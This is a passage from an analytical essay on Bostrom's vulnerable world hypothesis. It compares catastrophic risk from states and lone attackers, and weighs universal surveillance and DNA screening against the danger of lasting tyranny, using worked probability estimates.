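Fear of private attackers can also lead governments to do great harm abroad. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because it feared that Iraq's government would give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, but Iraq had no stockpiles of them. The Iraq Body Count project has since documented about 200,000 violent civilian deaths. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, says the subject has "a history of hype". Al-Qaeda never managed a mass killing with such weapons, although a militant Saudi cleric issued a ruling in May 2003 that permitted their use against large numbers of American civilians.

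#### Whether Bostrom's reply is enough

Bostrom anticipates much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress. He presents his argument as one reason for stronger governance, to be weighed against others, and doesn't say how the balance comes out. The strength of that reason depends on how probable his hypothesis is. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the surveillance system, and adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

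This is a fair answer to critics who accuse Bostrom of simply recommending a global police state, but a weaker one to Tabarrok, who claims that the surveillance would increase the risk of catastrophe. If Tabarrok is right, there is no gain in safety to weigh against the loss of liberty. Bostrom can't dismiss this as a familiar drawback, because it concerns the benefit he claims. It is also the sort of unfamiliar drawback that Hanson asked him to look for in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom's point about calm times is a partial reply, but he offers no evidence that the careful project would stay careful.

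The danger of tyranny also depends on which control a government adopts. Officials gain hardly any power over a person's politics when a supplier refuses to sell that person DNA. They would gain a great deal if everyone had to wear a camera around their neck, which is the kind of control Bostrom thinks would be necessary if a lone attacker could kill billions.

### Comparing the two dangers

Private attackers may be weaker than states but more numerous, so whether states are the greater danger depends on how many of them there are. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, together they would create a yearly risk of about 0.9%. About 9,000 private actors with a one-in-a-million chance each would create the same risk. On these assumptions, states remain the greater danger if cheap copying produces only a few hundred capable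 people. If it produces a million, the private risk is 63% a year, far more than the risk from states.

On present estimates, states cause far more deaths in an ordinary year than lone attackers. Righetti expected about 2,000 deaths a year from epidemics caused by lone attackers, or 14,000 if AI helped them and nobody added safeguards. Even the higher figure is about a ninth of the battle deaths in 2024. But a single pandemic or nuclear war could cause more deaths than decades of ordinary years, so these averages don't show which danger is worse.

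The threat of retaliation usually deters governments, but not attackers whom nobody can identify. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is encouraging but weak evidence that deterrence works, since even if the risk were 1% a year, there would be a 45% chance of going 80 years without nuclear use. Deterrence may also fail against a ruler who has nothing left to lose. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and supplies, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many others largely disobeyed.

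Dictators need helpers, as most private attackers have, and those helpers may refuse. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million. In the surveillance system Bostrom imagines, software does most of the watching. A technology that replaces a private attacker's accomplices could therefore also replace a dictator's, so people who worry about one of these risks should worry about both.

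How long the harm lasts matters as much as how likely it is. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union 69, and both had powerful foreign rivals. A world government would have none, so a tyrannical one might last much longer. Suppose that living under it removed a fifth of the value of each year of life, which is an invented figure. A population of 8.2 billion would then lose the equivalent of 1.64 billion years of life every year. An attack that killed 1.2 billion people, each with 40 years left to live, would destroy 48 billion years of life. The tyranny would do more harm than the attack after about 29 years. If the attack killed everyone, the tyranny would have to last 200 years to do as much harm, and longer if the people who would never be born were counted. People who expect humanity to recover from an attack therefore have more reason to fear permanent tyranny, and less reason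 to risk it, than people who expect extinction.

Whether universal surveillance is worth having also depends on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that private attackers will devastate civilisation this century, and surveillance would halve it to 5%. If lasting tyranny were as bad as devastation, surveillance would be worth having only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points. If tyranny were five times as bad, the limit would be 1 point. If the original chance of devastation were 1%, these limits would fall to 0.5 and 0.1 points.

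Nobody can estimate the effect of universal surveillance on the chance of tyranny to within a percentage point, but judging narrower controls doesn't require such precision. If mandatory DNA screening prevented only one in twenty of these disasters, it would cut the 10% risk by half a percentage point, and it is hard to see how checking orders for dangerous sequences could raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by that much.
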